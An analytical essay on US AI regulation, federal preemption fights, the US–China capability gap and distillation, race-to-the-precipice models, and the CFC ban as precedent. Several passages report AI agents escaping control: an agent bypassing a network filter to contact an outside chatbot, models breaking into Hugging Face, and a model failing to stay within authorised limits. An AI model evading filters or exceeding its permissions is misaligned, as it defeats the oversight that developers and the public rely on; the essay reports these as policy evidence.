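Some companies have fought state laws in court. On 9 April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally governed conduct outside Colorado, because it applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer built it. If so, xAI could not have avoided the law by moving, so suing was the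 better option. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law itself authorised discrimination.

Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. The suits may have influenced that decision.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which has banned AI tools that turn real photographs of people into sexual images. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban in September, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Neither law concerned catastrophic risk, but both cases show what a company may do when relocation would not help.

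OpenAI, meanwhile, has changed its position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it asked for a stronger version of a law it had opposed, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful systems, and both leading laboratories sent proposals. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, compares them:

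- Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, covering internal models that are much more capable than public ones. Independent evaluators would be paid from a state-run fund, so that developers did not pay their own examiners. If an evaluator confirmed a risk of catastrophe, the state attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development.
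- OpenAI wants yearly audits of whether companies follow their own published rules, with separate technical reviews when serious risks appear. It would make developers build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose.

Anthropic's proposal would let a court impose a capability limit on a single model. A company would be unlikely to propose such a power if it expected the power to ruin it. But both companies had reasons to make an offer, since a state was likely to write new rules anyway after AI agents had just escaped from a laboratory.

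This is good evidence about disclosure laws but very weak evidence about capability limits, which burden developers far more. OpenAI's 2024 warning was about SB 1047, which never took effect, so the warning remains untested.

The laws that passed are also a biased sample, because legislators removed the provisions that companies disliked most. A threat to leave can therefore succeed without anyone leaving, and this appears in the formula as a smaller domestic cut, D, rather than as leakage. These threats would be better tested if California adopted a strict rule, such as a court power to stop development or the cap on automated research that Newsom has proposed.

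### The argument for one federal rule

The technology industry objects mainly to the number of laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

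Most of those 131 laws have nothing to do with frontier models. Matt Schruers, who runs the association, cited, for example, online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it, Keith reports. Frontier developers do not yet face contradictions like that. A company could satisfy California, New York and Illinois by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in danger, and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires.

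But if every developer follows the strictest state's rules, that state in effect legislates for the whole country, and a voter in Ohio has no say in what California decides. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he warned that "all you need is one hostile actor" among the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). This objection is mild when the strictest rule is a reporting deadline, but it would be serious if a California judge could stop the development of a model that the whole country might use. The judge would also be deciding how much of the American lead over China to give up, probably without access to classified intelligence about that lead.

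Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide federal lawmakers. CSIS found some support for this in a federal draft published in June 2026, which was organised around the same duties as the state laws. But Fiefia agrees with opponents of state laws that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. SB 53 and its successors address those risks, so his position supports state frontier laws mainly as a substitute until a federal one exists.

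The case for a single rule therefore depends on what the rule would be. A federal law at least as strict as the state laws would end the duplication and give voters nationwide a say. A law that only cancelled state rules would address the complaint about Sacramento, but it would leave frontier developers with only voluntary commitments.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, offering little to replace those laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill had also failed by March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

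Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. But only Congress or the courts can cancel a state's law, so the task force has to win in court, one law at a time. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) compares the order with the Clean Air Act, in which Congress barred states from setting their own emission rules for new cars unless they obtained a federal waiver.

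In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would have barred states from regulating AI development but left them free to enforce general laws against developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). California's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it would be to separate the two kinds of regulation. The state is suing under general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, but its complaint is about how OpenAI built and tested its models.

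The June federal draft, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, came closer to a trade. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI, while still letting states regulate its use. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those requirements are stricter than SB 53, which has no compulsory audit. But they would have expired along with the freeze, and Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

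In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a court ruling on the administration's theories as a development to watch.

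The Justice Department announced on 5 November that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would absorb the one created to sue the states, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force has much wider duties, including prosecuting people who misuse AI, but its instructions still favour innovation "without burdensome regulation". The states could face fewer suits as a result, or better coordinated ones.

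The other change was the Democrats' victory in the elections. The new Congress has not yet met, but Trahan has begun rewriting the pending federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. California could then keep any rule stricter than the federal minimum, and it would remain unclear whether strict rules drive developers away. But somebody would have to decide which laws count as stricter. New York, for example, sets a shorter deadline than Illinois (72 hours rather than 15 days) but does not require an audit, which Illinois does.

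A federal law is still unlikely to pass soon without the president's agreement. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto by an administration that wants light regulation. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

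Republicans cannot pass a preemption law without Democratic votes, so the state laws will remain in force unless the parties compromise or a court intervenes. More may follow, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah, where Republicans hold power.

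## Whether China would overtake a United States that slowed down

Even if a slowdown drove no companies abroad, China might overtake the United States, depending on how far behind Chinese laboratories are now and how much they rely on American work to keep up.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines benchmark results into a single score for each model and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level. Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

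Estimates of China's lag normally give the time since the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese ones do now. For a slowdown, it would be more useful to know how long China will take to match today's best American model. That is a forecast, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and it depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI helps researchers.

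Epoch also dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so the true lead is probably longer. In its analysis of a US slowdown, ChinaTalk adds two months for this, based on the writer's personal estimate, which gives a lead of about nine months.

Most other estimates are close to Epoch's. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and AI risks, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, an expert interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* estimated six to eight months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports three to six months.

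Rankings based on users' comparisons, like the one Abiri cited, still show the two countries almost level. On Arena, the American advantage fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted in War on the Rocks. But people who compare everyday answers may not notice differences that matter in difficult work, and these percentages can't be converted into a lead in months.

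The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by ability. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the result when Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* discussed it. If it is right, China could be half a year behind the United States overall but level with it in one of the abilities that most worry American officials.

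The gap between American and Chinese models may have grown this autumn. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so part of the difference may come from the new tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and to copy American models.

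### What compute and copying explain

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Judging by how AI capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. Its evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and includes experiments that DeepSeek ran on its R1 model.

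A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation would then be worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Other writers use very different ratios because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, uses 9 to 1. This ratio compares total national compute, because Parrack wants to know how much AI each country could run in its economy and armed forces as well as in its laboratories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of total compute at 77% and China's at 12%, or about 6 to 1.

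| US advantage | What the ratio counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
| About 6 to 1 | Each country's total AI compute in 2025 | RAND |
| 9 to 1 | Each country's total AI compute in 2026 | Parrack |
| 16 to 1 | The leading laboratories of each country | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk |
| 50 to 1 | The AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

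The 16-fold and 3.5-fold estimates are hard to reconcile. If each country has roughly the same number of leading laboratories, a 16-fold advantage for the whole group should mean an advantage of roughly 16-fold per laboratory. The two estimates probably include different companies.

At three and a quarter months per doubling, a ratio of 16 gives a predicted lead of 13 months, a ratio of 9 gives about ten, and a ratio of 3.5 gives about six. Six months is already close to the gap that Epoch observes, so if the ratio is 3.5, distillation would explain very little of that gap.

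How much time each doubling of compute adds to a lead is also uncertain. In a discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant thought that a threefold yearly fall in the cost of matching an existing capability was too low an estimate, and that a 16- to 26-fold fall was probably too high. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute could match a given American model after 12 months if the cost fell 16-fold a year, or after about two and a half years if it fell threefold.

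There is more direct evidence that copying helps. American laboratories increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. This search takes a lot of compute, and a rival can skip much of it through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

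Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. American security agencies described the methods in September. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that the companies spread their requests over pools of paid accounts and send them through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from.

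Chinese laboratories can also follow American ones by means other than distillation. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and practice tasks, which vendors often sell much more cheaply some months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* therefore attributes part of the Chinese lag to waiting for exclusive contracts to end rather than to weaker research. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip and change jobs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a breakthrough at one laboratory can persuade others that the same thing is worth attempting.

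A researcher at the AI company Zyphra thinks distillation matters less. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he writes that laboratories mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. He thinks Chinese laboratories use distilled data because it is cheap, and that they could pay Chinese experts to write the same data if they had to. If he is right, an American slowdown would raise Chinese laboratories' costs and have a smaller effect on their speed.

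In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models, and he acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This is limited evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, because ByteDance is one company and Zhang was comparing it with rivals that still distilled.

### The effect of a slowdown on the lead

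Suppose the United States leads China by nine months and a law makes American laboratories lose six months of progress, for example by halting work for six months or halving its speed for a year. If China's pace does not depend on American progress, the lead falls to three months. If half of China's progress comes from following American work, Chinese laboratories lose three months of progress too, and the lead falls only to six months.

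| American progress forgone | China's pace is independent | Half of China's progress comes from following |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | US 3 months ahead | US 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | US 3 months behind | US 3 months ahead |

If the United States starts with a lead of G and its laboratories forgo S of progress, its lead after the slowdown is G − S(1 − f), where f is the share of Chinese progress that comes from following American laboratories. China catches up when S reaches G/(1 − f).

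These examples assume that Chinese chips, staff and spending stay the same, and that when American progress slows, the progress Chinese laboratories make by following it slows immediately and in proportion. But a laboratory seven months behind could keep learning from models that American companies have already released. The Chinese slowdown would therefore start late, and a short American pause might end before it had much effect on Chinese progress.

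The Institute for Progress says that distillation recovers half of the expected lead, but that does not mean f is one half, because distillation could close half of the gap without supplying half of each month's progress. Copying might keep Chinese laboratories 6.5 months ahead of where their own chips would put them, while those chips improve their models as fast as American models improve.

If China's own work, without copying, would leave it 13 months behind, then a United States that gave up six months of progress would see that gap shrink to seven months. Copying American models would shrink it further, but would help less as Chinese models approached the ones they were copying, so the lead would be between half a month and seven months. If the United States gave up 12 months, the lead would be between zero and one month. China would overtake only after the United States had given up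 about 13 months, because copying alone can't make a model better than the one it copies.

### Parrack's case that the United States can afford it

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would harm American security. He first argues that pacing may cause little or no delay because hurrying leads to setbacks, and his main example is OpenAI.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which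 had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during tests. According to Parrack, OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents misbehaved.

These events make it plausible that a laboratory could go more slowly and finish at about the same time. They are weaker evidence that the whole country could, because when one company stops, its American competitors can continue, and the best American models may keep improving at nearly full speed. If a law slows every American laboratory, no American competitor makes up the lost time. The country would recover some of that time only if the law prevented accidents that would otherwise have delayed the companies.

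Parrack's second argument is about compute. As AI does more of the research, chips increasingly act as researchers. He estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The increase in speed is smaller than the increase in compute because some research steps have to wait for others. (1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5.)

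By this estimate, an American laboratory could match the speed of its Chinese counterpart with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It would still pull ahead if it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory.

The ratio of 1.9 also helps to estimate f. A Chinese laboratory working alone at that disadvantage would make a little over six months of progress while an American one made 12, so the gap would grow by nearly six months a year. Recent estimates of the gap are still close to Epoch's average of seven months, so almost half of Chinese progress must come from another source, and following American laboratories is the obvious candidate. This inference is shaky, though, because Parrack expects compute to matter more for research speed as AI improves, so the ratio may be lower today.

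Parrack considers three objections to his argument:

- **China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** If China had four equal laboratories and merged them, the combined project would have slightly more compute than one American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of each. American companies might not be able to merge their research in response, because of the antitrust problem that Felstead raised. Parrack's national ratio helps here. He calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match it and have about 17 times as much left over for other uses.
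- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** If Chinese compute doubled, the American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and by the square-root rule it would still work about 1.3 times as fast. If Chinese compute quadrupled, the American laboratory would be slightly slower. The danger is real, since 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.
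- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Parrack's answer is that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as much AI. In cyber defence, it could assign several AI defenders to each Chinese attacker.

The figure of 17 assumes that the United States matches the Chinese effort only once. If five American laboratories each matched a pooled Chinese project, the remaining advantage would still be large, at about 13 to 1. Pooling therefore threatens the leading American company more than it threatens the United States as a whole.

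A merged Chinese project would not need nearly as much total compute as the United States has. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to production lines and argues that a country with fewer lines can still make one flagship product. But the Chinese government would have to order rival companies to combine, and it may not want to race to build the most advanced AI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. They could change their minds if an American slowdown looked like a chance to get ahead.

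The third answer is less reassuring, because greater numbers may not make up for weaker models. If one advanced model could find a flaw that every defending model had missed, running nine times as many defenders might not help.

### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. A government could limit what laboratories use to build models, for example by capping their compute or their use of AI to automate research. Or it could let them keep building but make them hold each new model longer for testing before release. The writer doesn't count the second as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories.

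A cap on compute would shorten the American lead by less than the size of the cap suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that halving American laboratories' compute would set them back about three and a quarter months, and cutting it to a quarter would set them back six and a half. Chinese laboratories would also have fewer new American models to learn from. The writer concludes that such limits would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

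This is less reassuring for a cap on automated research, because the rule of three and a quarter months per doubling comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems could do it many times faster, a laboratory that did without them might lose much more than the past relationship between chips and progress implies.

Delaying releases should protect the lead better than slowing development. If Chinese laboratories gain six months by following American ones, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would wait about six months longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even grow. American companies would lose revenue, but their customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese models.

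A delay might still alarm officials in Washington. Epoch dates models by public release, so a new six-month delay could make a seven-month lead look like one month until Chinese releases slowed as well. Officials who relied on Epoch's estimate might abandon the policy just as it started to work. Government evaluators with access to unreleased models could tell them the actual lead.

The greater drawback is that a release delay does little about accidents inside laboratories, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A spy could also steal a model while the company was holding it back. Parrack thinks slower development would give laboratories time to improve their security, but a release delay would not slow development. Limits on research address both problems more directly but would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk points out that a government could combine release delays with research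 limits.

### How a smaller lead affects caution

A smaller lead might also make a country less careful later, which is one reason some people oppose a unilateral pause. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, warns that rivals in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of losing.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised the idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winning team has a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

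In one model of an AI race, winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers that victory as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and each knows the other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If the leader did any more safety work, the follower would gain by doing less and overtaking it.

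To put this in months, suppose that a team could save 12 months by doing no safety work at all:

| Lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |

A smaller lead makes the outcome much more dangerous in both columns, so an early pause carries a risk in the model. If the United States used up six months of its nine-month lead without making its AI systems any safer, it would enter the last stage of the race only three months ahead.

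But in the model, the leader's safety work is itself a slowdown. When enmity is complete, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, which is Amodei's limit. When enmity is half as strong (e = 0.5), a leader with a three-month lead spends six months on safety. The follower doesn't try to overtake it, because winning would mean accepting at least a 75% chance of disaster, which is no better for the follower than letting the leader finish. A country can therefore slow down by more than its lead without being overtaken if its rival fears a disaster enough and doesn't hate losing too much.

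Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. If that holds for governments, better estimates of the lead could make the race more dangerous. But their model doesn't include one team following another, and it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower that cut corners and lost would do no harm. The percentages illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

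### When copying stops working

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies have an interest in the results, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

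ChinaTalk reports that researchers trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying, because the customer has to see the code and many of the steps that produced it. A Chinese laboratory can check the code by running it and then continue with its own reinforcement learning, which could make its model better than the one it copied.

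If the defences work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but China's progress will also depend less on American progress. With a 13-month lead over an independent rival, the United States can forgo 13 months of progress before China catches up, compared with 18 months if it has a nine-month lead over a rival that gets half of its progress from following American work. Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't assume both the full 13-month lead and a China that still slows as much when the United States does.

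Cutting off Chinese laboratories might also push them to do more original work. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang told ByteDance's staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to surpass the leader that way. The article compares this with the Soviet Union's exact copying of American computer chips, which kept it in second place. ByteDance can afford to be behind for a while because it earns money from other businesses, but most Chinese start-ups can't.

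### Open weights and self-improvement

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. If American companies held back a dangerous model for six months, people might be able to download something similar before the delay ended. The delay would still give defenders some time to prepare, but its value would depend on how far behind the best open model was, not on the larger gap between the two countries.

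Open weights could also help the United States if it fell behind, because American laboratories could study and copy Chinese open models, just as Chinese laboratories now learn from American models. A small Chinese lead might therefore not last. China could prevent this by keeping its best models private, and would have good reason to once it was ahead.

Recursive self-improvement could make even a small lead decisive. Suppose automated research makes progress five times as fast for the first laboratory to achieve it, and its rival achieves it three months later. By then the first laboratory will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old speed. This would favour the United States if it had kept a three-month lead, or China if the United States had fallen three months behind.

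China's shortage of chips makes it less likely to overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, and argues in *Why America Wins* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up then. Hindustan Times reports that some researchers at Chinese laboratories suspect AI self-improvement will need sophisticated infrastructure that companies accustomed to copying won't have.

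The risk of being overtaken would be greatest if the United States alone capped automated research. Its laboratories would be waiting at the point where progress speeds up while Chinese laboratories approached it, and misjudging the American lead by a few months could decide who passed that point first. Epoch's estimates of the gap since 2023 have varied by ten months, so officials who planned to keep three months of the lead in reserve could not be sure they had any left.

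## Whether other countries follow: the 1978 aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

The United States would have less reason to fear being overtaken if other countries adopted the same limits. The most encouraging precedent concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. Nine years later it and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to a worldwide phase-out of CFCs. The order of events alone doesn't show that the ban led to the treaty, because a lot else happened in those nine years.

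### How the United States came to act first

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom could destroy large numbers of ozone molecules, which shield the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had not yet observed the predicted loss of ozone.

DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, asked the government to wait two or three years for better evidence. *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, reports that the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

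Companies and states acted on CFCs before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. According to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 41% before the federal ban took effect.

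Federal agencies ordered the ban in March 1978 and phased it in from October. It exempted essential products such as some inhaled medicines. Sweden planned to start a phase-out in June 1979, and Canada had persuaded companies to cut back voluntarily while it prepared rules. Norway also banned non-essential uses.

### What happened abroad

Most of Europe responded to the ban with weaker measures. In 1980 the European Community agreed to stop adding CFC production capacity and to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30% from 1976 levels. West Germany's industry had already promised its government a similar cut.

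Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter of New York University interviewed European executives at about this time for a chapter in *Global Environmental Resources* (Siebert, 1982). Nearly all thought the EPA had been too impulsive, yet their companies were preparing products without CFCs. They expected European governments to adopt American rules eventually, and they could buy the new American sprays and analyse them. This is good evidence that the American example had some influence, though hydrocarbon propellants were also cheaper, which would have attracted some companies anyway.

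The British and French manufacturers ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont and its American competitors lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban.

But a country can lose market share without any leakage. Suppose it produces half of the world's CFCs and cuts its output by two-thirds, roughly aerosols' share of CFC use in rich countries in 1974. Even if foreign factories produce no more than before, its share of world output falls from 50% to 25%. Gladwin and colleagues put the American share of world emissions at about half before the ban and at 20 to 25% after it, so most of the fall could have happened without leakage.

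The ban also limited leakage by covering the sprays that Americans could buy, so a company could not escape it by moving a factory abroad. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, which kept most production close to customers.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, used production data from 1958 to 1987 to test whether producers changed their behaviour in anticipation of the treaty. They also conclude that foreign producers became more aggressive as they moved into markets that Americans had held, which would suggest leakage. But they estimate that from 1975 to 1982 foreign output rose by 1.69 tonnes for each extra tonne the United States produced. Taken literally, this means that foreign output would also have fallen when American output fell, which is the opposite of leakage. The estimate may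 partly reflect demand that rose and fell in many countries at once.

Growth in other uses of CFCs was a bigger problem than leakage. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in CFC use in American aerosols by the mid-1980s. Most of this growth was probably not leakage, because people would have bought more refrigerators and cars anyway. The ban may have contributed a little to it, since it left American factories with spare capacity and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

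Auffhammer and colleagues report that world CFC production fell by an average of 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982 and then grew by about 6% a year until 1987. At those rates, output in 1987 was about the same as in 1974.

### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose this. The proposal failed, partly because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and partly because the Reagan administration was unsympathetic. Public interest had also faded once CFCs were out of most spray cans, which suggests that a cheap initial restriction can reduce the pressure for more expensive ones.

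Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter thought it would be a mistake for the United States to go further alone. They wrote that the costs to the country "will be enormous" but that the benefits would be small without coordinated action abroad. There were no ready substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators and foam, and most emissions now came from other countries. They also argued that the United States had given the rest of the world a free ride. It had already made its cheapest cuts, so it had little left to bargain with and might have to offer other countries something else, such as trade concessions.

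They were probably right about the cost of going further alone. Their fear about bargaining power looks exaggerated in hindsight, because European governments signed the treaty in 1987 even though the United States had made its aerosol cuts years before. But they also mention the hope that the ban would have a powerful "demonstration effect", which looked exaggerated for several years.

### From deadlock to treaty

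In 1983 Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group to press for cuts, and the United States joined later that year. The group wanted other countries to reduce aerosol use as its members had. The European Community, by then the largest producer, also proposed that others adopt the rule it already had at home, a ban on new production capacity. The Toronto Group objected that this would freeze market shares (Militello 2019, *The Battle of Montreal*).

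The two sides could therefore agree only on a general convention, which they completed in Vienna in March 1985. It required countries to take appropriate measures but named no chemical, and a separate resolution set 1987 as the target for a binding treaty.

That spring, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every year. Models had predicted a slow decline, and nobody had expected a hole. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause.

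In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and the company decided that production should not rise above its existing level. In September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont then did the same.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), the protocol's members agreed to cut the production and import of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998.

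### What the ban contributed

Scholars disagree about what caused the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe think the ozone hole broke the deadlock, because the image frightened the public in a way a gradual decline could not. Militello thinks historians have overestimated the discovery and that it had little effect on the negotiations. Both may be partly right. Governments signed before there was proof that chlorine had caused the hole, so the hole could not have settled the scientific argument, but it could have made delay look reckless.

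In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) attributes much of the change to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who influenced the United States and DuPont and, through them, everyone else.

DuPont also expected to make money from substitutes. Its CFC business earned little, but the company had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s and expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so only government action could create the market. DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes when regulation looked unlikely. It supported a treaty on the understanding that European producers would not gain an advantage from it.

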